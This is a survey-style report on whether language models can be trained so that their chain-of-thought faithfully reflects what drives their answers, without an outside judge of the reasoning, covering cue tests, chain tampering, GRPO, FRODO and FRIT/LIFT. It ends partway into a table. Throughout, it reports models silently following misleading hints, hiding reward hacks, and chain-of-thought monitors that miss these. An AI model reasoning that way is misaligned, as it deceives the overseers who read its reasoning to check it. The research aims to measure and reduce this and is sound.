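# Can a language model be trained to reason faithfully without an external verifier?

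## What faithful reasoning means and what counts as an external verifier

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes between a prompt and its final answer. Models solve many hard problems better when they write one, and people read it to learn how the model reached its answer. The chain can mislead them, because nothing in the way a model generates text forces its answer to depend on the chain. A chain of thought is *faithful* when the answer depends on it and it states what drove the answer. Researchers have proposed several training objectives meant to produce faithful chains, some of which use no outside judge of the reasoning.

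A school problem from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, shows how reasoning can be unfaithful. The problem asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model usually finds the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt includes the false hint 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may write the same steps, copy the false sum into the last one and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), by Jia, Benton and Easley, describes a starker form of the failure, in which the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought stays nearly the same, so someone who read only the chain could not tell where the answer came from.

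The prompt (P) can influence the answer (A) in two ways. It can shape the chain of thought (C), which then shapes the answer (P → C → A). It can also influence the answer directly (P → A), because the model draws on all the preceding text, including the prompt, when it writes its answer. In the starker case, the hint influenced the answer directly.

### Three properties

Jia and colleagues split faithfulness into three properties, which they go on to use in training. A chain has *sufficiency* if it contains enough to determine the answer:

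$$H(A \mid C) \ \text{is low.}$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the chain. A vague or off-topic chain leaves it high. A chain has *completeness* if, for someone who already knows the chain, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \approx 0.$$

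The quantity I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about a second, given a third. A large value means that the direct route carries information. *Necessity* is a causal condition, which requires that the answer change when someone changes the chain, C. Reading transcripts cannot establish necessity because testing it requires intervening on C.

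A toy version of the triangle shows how to measure sufficiency and completeness. Suppose half the prompts carry the hint, the chain is identical in all of them, and the answer is 32 with the hint and 30 without. Given only the chain, the two answers are equally likely, so H(A|C) is 1 bit. The prompt determines the answer, so H(A|P,C) is 0 and I(P;A|C) is 1 bit. The chain is therefore neither sufficient nor complete. If the model instead chose between 30 and 32 by coin flip, whatever the prompt, H(A|C) would still be 1 bit but I(P;A|C) would be 0, and the chain would count as complete in a degenerate way. Necessity can fail even when the chain is sufficient and complete. For example, a model that has memorised 5! = 120 can write out the multiplication correctly and still answer 120 after someone corrupts the working.

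Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is slightly too strong. Entropy is never negative, so I(P;A|C) cannot exceed H(A|C), and a chain that entirely determines the answer must also be complete. Their sufficiency and completeness scores diverge in experiments because they measure sufficiency with a separate reference model and completeness mainly with the model under test.

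The formulas capture one half of faithfulness, the answer's dependence on the chain, but do not guarantee the other half, disclosure of what caused the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question about which culture people once knew as the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, the model correctly answers Mississippian. When the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model can switch to Hohokam and write a chain that simply asserts that the Hohokam had the mounds. Anyone who reads that chain can predict the answer, so it is sufficient and therefore complete. If the answer follows the argument, the chain may well be necessary too. All three conditions can therefore hold even though the cue changed the answer through the mediated route, by changing the argument, and the chain never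 mentions the professor.

Something similar happens on harder tasks. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult medical cases and compared the answers with and without particular facts about the patient. They singled out cases where the chain of thought was clearly necessary because the model reached the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may need the chain for one part of the task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another fact affects the answer separately. Or the fact may slightly affect many steps of the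 chain without being the subject of any of them.

### Plausibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, before chains of thought were widely used. They also argued that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness and that nobody can collect labels for it, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the system reached it.

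If they are right, the problem with human verifiers exists before training begins. A person who rewards chains that look right is rewarding plausibility, and may get more of it without any gain in faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness was close to unattainable, because an explanation always leaves something out, and wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The formulas above, which use "low" and "near zero", are best read that way. Researchers still confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal workings for one of their main claims.

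The other property, monitorability, is how well a reader can tell from the chain what the model is doing, for instance whether it is cheating on a test. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 for shifting attention from faithfulness to monitorability. Monitorability is a weaker demand than faithfulness because a reader needs only a usable sign of the behaviour. Fu, Li and colleagues point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) that a chain can supply such a sign without explaining how the model reached its answer.

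Monitorability also depends on who is reading, so a poor monitor could misjudge a chain even if it reflects the model's computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, offer a case in each direction. In the first, a model analysed code for security flaws. Removing an internal signal associated with spotting a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random signals were removed, which is modest evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the chain, the answer and the reference answer. The jury's grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while marking everything correct would have scored 53%.

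Li and colleagues' other case used hints from an authority. A monitor distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it had not, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the chain may not have helped the monitor, as they acknowledge. The security case is more useful, though even there they do not claim to have established full faithfulness.

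### Two early tests

Work by two groups in 2023 became the template for measuring faithfulness in language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biases to prompts. In one version, they reordered the options in worked multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question. The models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought, and argued in detail for wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

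In a later cue test, Chua and Evans kept only the questions on which a model switched to the cued answer, then had a judge model decide whether the chain described the cue's influence. A chain that only repeated the professor's opinion did not pass. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, passed 59% of the time on the professor cue, and its non-reasoning counterpart 7%. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer gave the question as the reason. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint, and found that in 11.8% of them the model acknowledged the hint in neither its chain nor its visible answer. He searched the chains for keywords related to the hint, a looser standard than the judge's, so the two sets of figures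 are not directly comparable.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's chain of thought and left the prompt unchanged. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains for each question. To see whether the model had settled on its answer early, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. They also had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the people own at least four. The model was evidently using the chain, because when the 24% was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, did not find that among the options, and chose 4.67%.

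How much the model relied on its chain of thought varied by task. Cutting the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The rate had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The team suspected that a model relies less on its chain when it can already answer confidently.

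Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with rows of dots to test whether the benefit came only from extra computing time, and accuracy did not rise. They then had a model paraphrase the chain without seeing the question, to test whether the wording held information that the model could decode but a human reader could not. Accuracy barely changed. These results come from one 2023 model, and the team acknowledged that it had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check any of its tests against.

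The cue test is meant to measure whether a model discloses a hint that influenced its answer, and the tampering test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, so a model can pass one and fail the other. Researchers also dispute whether each test measures what it is meant to. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

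### Training with an answer checker

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good attempts at a task and makes it more likely to repeat them. An answer checker is a program or label that scores only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero with a reward that had two equally weighted parts. One part rewarded correctness, which a program checked by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. The other rewarded format, chiefly putting the chain of thought between the required tags. The developers deliberately placed no constraint on what the chain contained. They also did not use a learned model to score reasoning tasks, because they had found such models prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns the reward by a shortcut that does not do the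 intended task. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but the reward did not measure whether the chain produced the answer or merely preceded it.

The algorithm behind this result is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of G responses, each with its own chain and answer, and the checker assigns them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response then receives an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

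$$\text{adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of four responses are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. When all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training beyond that penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, which matters for faithfulness because training rewards a sentence that had no bearing on the right answer as much as one that led to it.

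### What counts as a verifier

"Verifier" can mean a checker of answers or a checker of reasoning. *OPV* (2025) separates outcome-based verifiers, which only check whether the final answer matches the known one, from process-based verifiers, which go through the reasoning step by step. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a language model does both under different instructions. It receives only the final answer when checking answers, and only the reasoning when deciding whether that reasoning is enough to support a correct answer.

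In this report, an external verifier is one that checks a model's reasoning, so a method can use an answer checker throughout training and still count as having no external verifier. Most process-based verifiers would be of limited help with faithfulness because they check whether the steps are correct. They would accept a flawless derivation that the model wrote to justify an answer it had already settled on.

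In practice the methods differ in how much outside help they take, roughly in the following descending order.

| Source of help | What it works from | What it gives to training |
|---|---|---|
| Person or judge model | The chain, often with the prompt and answer | A rating of the reasoning |
| Simulator | The chain for one question | A prediction of the model's answer to another question |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | An estimate of what information they contain |
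| Frozen earlier copy of the model | The prompt, sometimes with extra instructions | Text to imitate, or a baseline to stay close to |
| Answer checker | The final answer | A score for correctness |
| The model's own probabilities | Prompt, chain and answer | How likely the answer is with or without the chain |

Judges, simulators and probes all count as external verifiers here. A simulator makes the reward depend on what a second model can infer from the chain, even though it never rates the chain. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a simulator for measurement. A predictor sees the model's chain and answer for one question, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The score is the gain in accuracy over a predictor without the chain. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and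 someone has to supply the labels it learns from. Li and colleagues trained probes that detected steps of security reasoning well, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so the probes' accuracy did not show that the model was using those steps.

A frozen earlier copy of the model is hard to classify as an external verifier or not. GRPO uses the copy only to keep the model in training from drifting too far from it, not to judge outputs. In one of Fu and colleagues' methods, the copy writes example chains of reasoning, with extra instructions to describe how it uses a hint or responds to it. The model in training then learns to imitate these chains without the instructions. The copy has no abilities that the model lacked at the start, but people decided what its chains should contain, and a language model screened them for unclear descriptions and for reasoning that did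 not match the answer. The method therefore includes a verifier, even if the copy is not one.

A reward based on the model's own probabilities requires no second party. Anyone who can run the model can compute the probability it assigns to its answer with and without the chain of thought, and training can reward the difference. The benefit is limited. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a chain must share some information with the output for a monitor to succeed, but that this is not enough. Fu and colleagues add that rewarding the shared information can fill the chain with material unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect.

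## What ordinary training does to faithfulness

Most language models go through two kinds of training, and neither has an objective that includes a term for faithfulness. In next-token training, a model learns to predict each piece of existing text from what comes before it. In reinforcement learning on answers alone, it earns a reward when a checker accepts its answer. Either could still produce faithful chains of thought if using the chain were the easiest way to do well, so an objective designed for faithfulness has to produce more faithful reasoning than they already do.

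### Next-token training

Nobody knows how a large language model really reached a given answer, which makes it hard to study where unfaithfulness comes from. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoided the problem by training very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, from scratch on arithmetic. One example looks like this:

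$$\underbrace{2 \times 9 - 19}_{P} \;\to\; \underbrace{18 - 19}_{C} \;\to\; \underbrace{96}_{A}$$

The numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The chain does the multiplication and the answer does the subtraction.

The team then replaced one of the multiplied numbers in the prompt with a random number in a fraction ε_P of the examples, and replaced the product in the chain in a fraction ε_C. They kept the correct answer to the original problem, so noise in the prompt or the chain made that part a worse guide to the answer.

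Wang and colleagues used two definitions of faithfulness. Under the first, a chain is faithful if both the written step and the answer match the correct arithmetic. A model could pass this test by working out the answer directly from the prompt, with the correct step serving only as an explanation. The second definition rules that out by changing the number in the chain and looking at what the model answers. It has two extreme cases:

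$$\text{stepwise: } A = f_C(C) \ \text{for every } P; \qquad \text{skip-step: } A = f_P(P) \ \text{for every } C.$$

Here f_C is the correct final step and f_P is the correct solution to the whole problem. A skip-step model uses only the direct route.

With clean data, a model can predict every answer perfectly by working stepwise or by skipping the chain, so the training objective favors neither strategy. The models still learned to work stepwise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since the answer is one operation away from the chain and two away from the prompt. When they made the prompt harder, with three operations, it took more noise in the chain before the models began to skip it.

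Up to a critical level of noise in the chain, changing the chain nearly always changed the answer. Above that level, the models increasingly ignored the change. In a run with noise levels of 0.01 in the prompt (ε_P) and 0.1 in the chain (ε_C), the model first learned the format, then learned to work step by step. Later it became uncertain, and when the prompt and chain disagreed it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers. It eventually skipped the chain, because when the prompt and chain disagree in that data, the chain is about eleven times as likely to be the corrupted one. With both levels at 0.1 the model stayed uncertain, and when the original levels were swapped it kept working step by step.

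Wang and colleagues conclude that prolonged training on written reasoning may reduce faithfulness. In their runs, faithfulness fell only when the reasoning chain was at least as noisy as the prompt, and it is unclear what noise levels in a real training corpus would be equivalent.

Their experiment on shortcuts is harder to interpret. It used problems such as (a − b) × c, where a model can answer 0 without working through the steps if c is 0, and they report that such shortcuts encourage skipping. But they measure skipping by how often the answer stays the same when the chain is changed. When c is 0, the answer stays the same after any change, even in a model that works strictly step by step. Their text also reports a lower value on the shortcut problems, which by their own definition would mean less skipping.

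### Reinforcement learning on answers alone

The best-known test of how reinforcement learning affects faithfulness is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They measured faithfulness with the cue test. According to Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose*, they hypothesized that training on more complex tasks, which require more reasoning, would make the chain reflect the model's working more accurately.

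Verbalization rose at first from a low base, with relative gains of 63% and 41% on two tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the rate soon levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions.

The team also looked at reward hacking. In one example, the model picks a wrong answer that earns the reward, and its chain gives no genuine reason for the choice. Models that had learned such hacks mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases, according to The Decoder. This is unsurprising, since the reward is the same whether or not the chain mentions the hack. Jia and colleagues likewise found that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model leaves its shortcuts largely unmentioned.

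Verbalization is only one half of faithfulness. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the other half, the answer's dependence on the chain. They cut the chain off at each token in turn and compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full chain:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p(A \mid P, C_{1:k}),\ p(A \mid P, C)\big).$$

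CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, T is the length of the chain and C₁:ₖ is its first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If the model's answer is already fixed before it starts writing, CIR is near zero. CIR would also be low if the chain reached its result early and the rest only checked it, so it can understate how much the answer depends on the chain.

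Their second score, which they call sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses an outside model, GPT-4o-mini. The model reads the chain with the stated answer deleted and solves the problem twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain passes if both attempts give the same answer. This is closer to completeness than to sufficiency in Jia and colleagues' sense, because it tests whether the question adds anything to the chain.

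Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 puzzles. On a puzzle that asks for a series of matrix operations, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to vague plans or partial restatements of the task. On advanced geometry, it wrote out slopes, line equations and an intersection, and both CIR and SR rose.

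The likely reason is that the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a model that had to answer immediately. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, this model did about as well as the reasoning model, and slightly better on average. On the rest, the reasoning model's final accuracy was 0.18 higher. Both scores rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Among puzzles with smaller improvements, SR fell on 63%.

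They also found two ways to raise the scores. On eight puzzles where both scores were close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. CIR had dropped from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning, but after 64 examples of o3-mini's reasoning it climbed to about 0.4. The second way was to add CIR or SR to the reward, without the examples. Accuracy stayed about the same, and rewarding one score generally raised the other, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a rise in the rewarded score. The CIR reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so it needs nothing external except the answer checker, while the SR reward needs GPT-4o-mini.

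### When monitorability rises

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report a more hopeful but conditional result. They used GRPO to train two models that already wrote long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded correctness and, with a tenth of the weight, format. They varied the training data across mathematics, code, science and instruction following. For instruction following, a program checked whether each response obeyed stated constraints.

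Monitorability here means how well a monitor, another language model, can tell from the chain that a misleading hint influenced the answer. The score multiplies the monitor's success on influenced answers by its success on the others:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{flagged}}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1},\, 1\right) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_0 \cdot \text{TNR}_1}.$$

The model gives the hinted answer at rate p₁ with the hint and p₀ without it. "Flagged" is the share of hinted answers, given with the hint present, that the monitor attributes to the hint. TNR₀ is the share of responses without a hint that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and TNR₁ is the same share for responses where the hint is present but the model does not follow it. Suppose a hint raises the hinted answer from 10% to 50% of responses. The hint then accounts for 80% of the hinted answers, so a monitor that flags 40% of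 them has caught half of those the hint caused. If TNR₀ and TNR₁ are both 90%, the score is 0.45.

The table gives the gains averaged over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge. The first column compares the best point in the first 300 steps with the start of training, and the second compares later training with that best point.

| Training data | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
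| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

This way of counting explains part of the contrast between the columns, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to look like a gain, and later training then has to exceed it to show a further gain. Still, Anthropic also found an early rise followed by a plateau. The effect of the training data is harder to dismiss. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and substantially on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

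Adding a stage of instruction-following training after the other domains gave the highest peaks, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. However, those runs lasted 1,200 steps, while the others lasted 800.

Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relation between monitorability and accuracy. The correlation was positive in some domains and negative in others, and the pattern differed between the two models. Average monitorability was 0.21 after training only on problems the model seldom solved, compared with 0.39 after training on easy problems. They suspect that rewards were too rare for the model to learn much from the hard problems. Allowing longer responses during mathematics training also lowered monitorability, from 0.36 to 0.29, even though accuracy improved slightly.

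Xiong and colleagues' analysis of attention inside the models bears most directly on faithfulness. Monitorability rose as the chain and the answer put more attention on the prompt, but tended to be lower when the answer put more attention on the chain. Attention weights do not establish what caused an answer, but they warn that a model could score well on monitorability by describing the prompt closely while its answer still came straight from the prompt. To check this, the researchers altered the conclusion at the end of a chain and recorded whether the answer followed. The results mostly tracked monitorability for Qwen3-4B, but did so less consistently for the smaller model. Most of the altered chains came from other, stronger models, so even this check does not quite show whether a model depends on its own reasoning.

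### Why the studies disagree

Yu's and Xiong's teams can both be right because they measured different things. Xiong and colleagues mainly measured whether the chain mentions a hint, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the answer depends on the chain. A model can become better at mentioning hints while its answers become less dependent on the chain, and the attention results are at least compatible with that.

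Another difference is that the models in the monitorability study had already learned to reason at length, whereas Qwen2.5-3B had not. An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that this matters a great deal, because the same reinforcement learning raised CIR when it followed examples of o3-mini's reasoning and lowered it without them. The puzzles mattered too, since models could learn to solve many of them without any reasoning. No one has yet run both measures on the same models and tasks while changing one factor at a time, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

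Studies using other measures also have mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations by how much they help predict a model's behaviour, and finds that the score rises as the Olmo 3 models go through post-training. The highest score, 34.3%, came after the longest reinforcement learning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, reinforcement learning for accuracy often lowered faithfulness as training went on.

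### Do hard tasks force faithfulness?

Results may be better on hard tasks because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that for sufficiently difficult tasks, some of the reasoning must pass through the chain. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly recommends thinking of the chain as a scratchpad rather than a report on the model's reasoning.

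Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on a task where every correct step is known. A model tracks four letters as they swap places between numbered boxes, and writes the full arrangement after each swap. Without written steps, every model that could do the task fell to chance accuracy, about 4%, once there were four or more swaps. Xin then replaced one arrangement in the chain with a wrong one. The smallest Qwen3 models carried the error into their answer 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97% to 100% of the time.

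This dependence was present before post-training. From 4 billion parameters upward, Qwen3 models with and without post-training differed by at most 0.03. Next-token training therefore seems to be enough to make a capable model use the text when the task requires it. The result may not apply to free-form reasoning, because the prompt contained worked examples in the required format and the post-trained models ran with their usual long reasoning switched off.

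More natural tasks show a similar pattern. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct chain and made the model continue from there. When they changed numbers, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong final answer 4% of the time on school mathematics and 65% of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers much less often, between 3% and 17% across three sets of tasks.

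A distilled model that avoids the error may have noticed and corrected it in writing, in which case the answer still depends on the chain, or it may have silently ignored the error, in which case the answer does not. Jia and Mu could not reliably separate the two. Among Gemma's continuations that avoided the error, the share that a judge model classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

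The cue tests seem to show the opposite. Models disclosed hints less often on harder questions, both in Anthropic's study, as Computing reports, and in the work of Xiong and colleagues. But a hint makes a hard question easy, which reduces the conflict. Tracking twelve swaps takes many steps, while copying the letter that a professor suggested takes almost none. A reward hack is attractive because it avoids the work in the same way. Difficulty forces a model to write down the calculation only if the model actually does the calculation.

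Even when the model does the work, the argument covers only the reasoning that needs the text. Korbak and colleagues note that other relevant reasoning may never appear, so a chain could contain harmless steps while the incriminating ones stay hidden. In Bürger and colleagues' medical cases, for example, the patient's sex had an influence that went unmentioned. Fewer tasks will also count as "hard" as models learn to do more without writing.

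### Deliberative Credit Assignment

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to extend this pressure to tasks that lack it. An answer checker first sets the total reward. For a successful response, other models then read the chain, without access to the original model's internal state, and pick out the steps that contributed to the solution. Training either rewards only those steps, instead of rewarding every token equally as GRPO does, or rewrites the chain to leave out the useless ones.

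When the chain is faithful, the reviewers can credit the steps that produced the answer, so the model learns more efficiently than when an unfaithful chain leads them to credit the wrong steps. According to the post, faithful reasoning should therefore spread. The post also argues that the model gains nothing by fooling the reviewers, because they only divide up the reward and cannot increase it.

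Both arguments have gaps. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not its chain is faithful. Faithful chains are supposed to gain their advantage from faster learning later, but an ordinary training update makes the credited tokens more likely without comparing how much the model learned from different chains. Reviewers who are fooled can still steer training without changing the total reward. The old problem of rewarding plausibility therefore remains, because steps that look useful to the reviewers become more common whether or not those steps did anything.

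The proposal also depends on the model learning better when its reasoning gets better credit, which may not happen on some tasks. Yu and colleagues' direct-answer experiment shows that a model can learn some tasks just as well with no reasoning. According to the post, explanations after the fact may be good enough for some problems, but complex reasoning will probably be different.

No one appears to have published a test of the method. The post describes the idea as "at the theoretical stage". The plan is to start with mathematical word problems, then move on to logic puzzles and open-ended tasks. The planned measurements include accuracy, chain length and agreement among reviewers, but not whether the answer depends on the chain. The method would still need an external verifier, because it would use several outside models as reviewers and train only where they agree. The post treats success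 without them as a risk, because if a model could review its own reasoning equally well, its ability might improve without any gain in interpretability.

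## Training on altered reasoning steps

Several groups have turned Lanham and colleagues' planted-mistake test into a training method. They alter a reasoning step, observe the effect on the answer, and train the model so that its answer responds to the change. They are therefore targeting necessity. The methods differ mainly in who writes the altered step and what answer the model is trained to give afterwards.

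### FRODO

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRODO, an early method for small models. One model reads the question and writes a chain of thought, and a second model reads both and gives the answer. Larger language models, mainly GPT-3, wrote the training chains. Each question has a correct chain, C⁺, which supports the right answer, A⁺, and a counterfactual chain, C⁻, which supports a different answer, A⁻.

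The chain-writing model learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here the correct chain is the preferred one. The answering model minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log p(A^+ \mid P, C^+)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log p(A^- \mid P, C^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,h(P, C^+, A^+) - h(P, C^-, A^+)\,]\big)$$

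The language-model loss teaches the model to give the right answer after a correct chain. On its own it does little for faithfulness, because a model could minimise it by working from the question and ignoring the chain. The counterfactual loss removes that option. The same question now calls for two different answers, and only the chain tells the model which one to give. In the margin-ranking loss, h is the model's raw score for an answer, and the right answer has to score higher after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one, by at least the margin m. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the bracket, which would reward the reverse of what Paul and colleagues describe.)

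FRODO raised the accuracy of a 770-million-parameter model by 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points on four sets of questions, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-3's chains. To measure how much the model's answers depended on its chain, the team swapped in a chain that GPT-4 had written for a slightly different question. For "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", for example, the new chain might compare Poseidon with Neptune, also a sea god. A model that uses its chain should then get the original question wrong more often. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the swap lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter FRODO model by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. On another set the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points. When FRODO was trained without the counterfactual loss, the StrategyQA drop was 34.6 points, so that loss accounted for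 much of the difference between FRODO and ordinary fine-tuning.

These gains are real but modest, and they don't show that the model follows the reasoning. Paul and colleagues noticed that in multiple-choice tasks the reasoning chain often contains the answer, and that models trained with standard fine-tuning learn to copy it. Copying would also satisfy all three of FRODO's losses.

### From FRIT to LIFT

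*FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to write both the chain and the answer, and takes its training data from that model's own attempts instead of borrowed chains. For example, the model might be asked how many pens are left if a shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 9 pens. It writes "4 × 6 = 24", then "24 − 9 = 15", and answers 15.

FRIT searches a corpus of 350,000 facts for one on a similar subject, and a language model rewrites it in the style of the original step. The first step might become "5 + 7 = 12", which is true but irrelevant. The model then continues from the altered step. If the answer is no longer 15, FRIT treats the original step as important and keeps it. If the answer is still 15, FRIT deletes the original step and everything after it, has the model write a new continuation that reaches 15, and tests the new step. This repeats until every step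 has passed.

The finished chain becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair. The rejected response is the model's first chain with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Both end in the same answer. Swaroop and colleagues ran three rounds of training with 480 questions each, and rebuilt the pairs before every round because which steps matter can change as the model's weights change.

The later version of the method, called LIFT, replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded score. If C̃ is the chain with the altered step, the score is the drop in the log probability of the answer:

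$$s = \log p(A \mid P, C) - \log p(A \mid P, \tilde{C}).$$

In the pens problem, suppose the altered step is "4 × 6 = 28", and the model gives the answer 15 a probability of 0.96 after the original chain and 0.24 after the altered one (both probabilities are invented). The score is then s = ln(0.96/0.24) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A model that detects the mistake, or that works from the question instead of the altered chain, might still give 15 a probability of 0.80, for a score of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. LIFT discards scores under 0.5, so it would exclude this second case from the training data. With natural logarithms, an example meets that cutoff only if the answer is at least about 1.65 times as likely after the original chain as after the altered one.

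The score measures only how much less likely the model becomes to answer 15. A model that switches to 19, the answer that follows from 28, gets the same score as a model that guesses. FRODO's counterfactual loss is stricter because it specifies the answer that the altered chain should lead to.

Swaroop and colleagues tested FRIT with two models on GSM8K (school word problems), SVAMP (simpler word problems) and StrategyQA. In the table, faithfulness is the average share of steps that count as important, and "before" refers to the model writing a chain of thought without FRIT training.

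| Model and test | Faithfulness before (%) | After (%) | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
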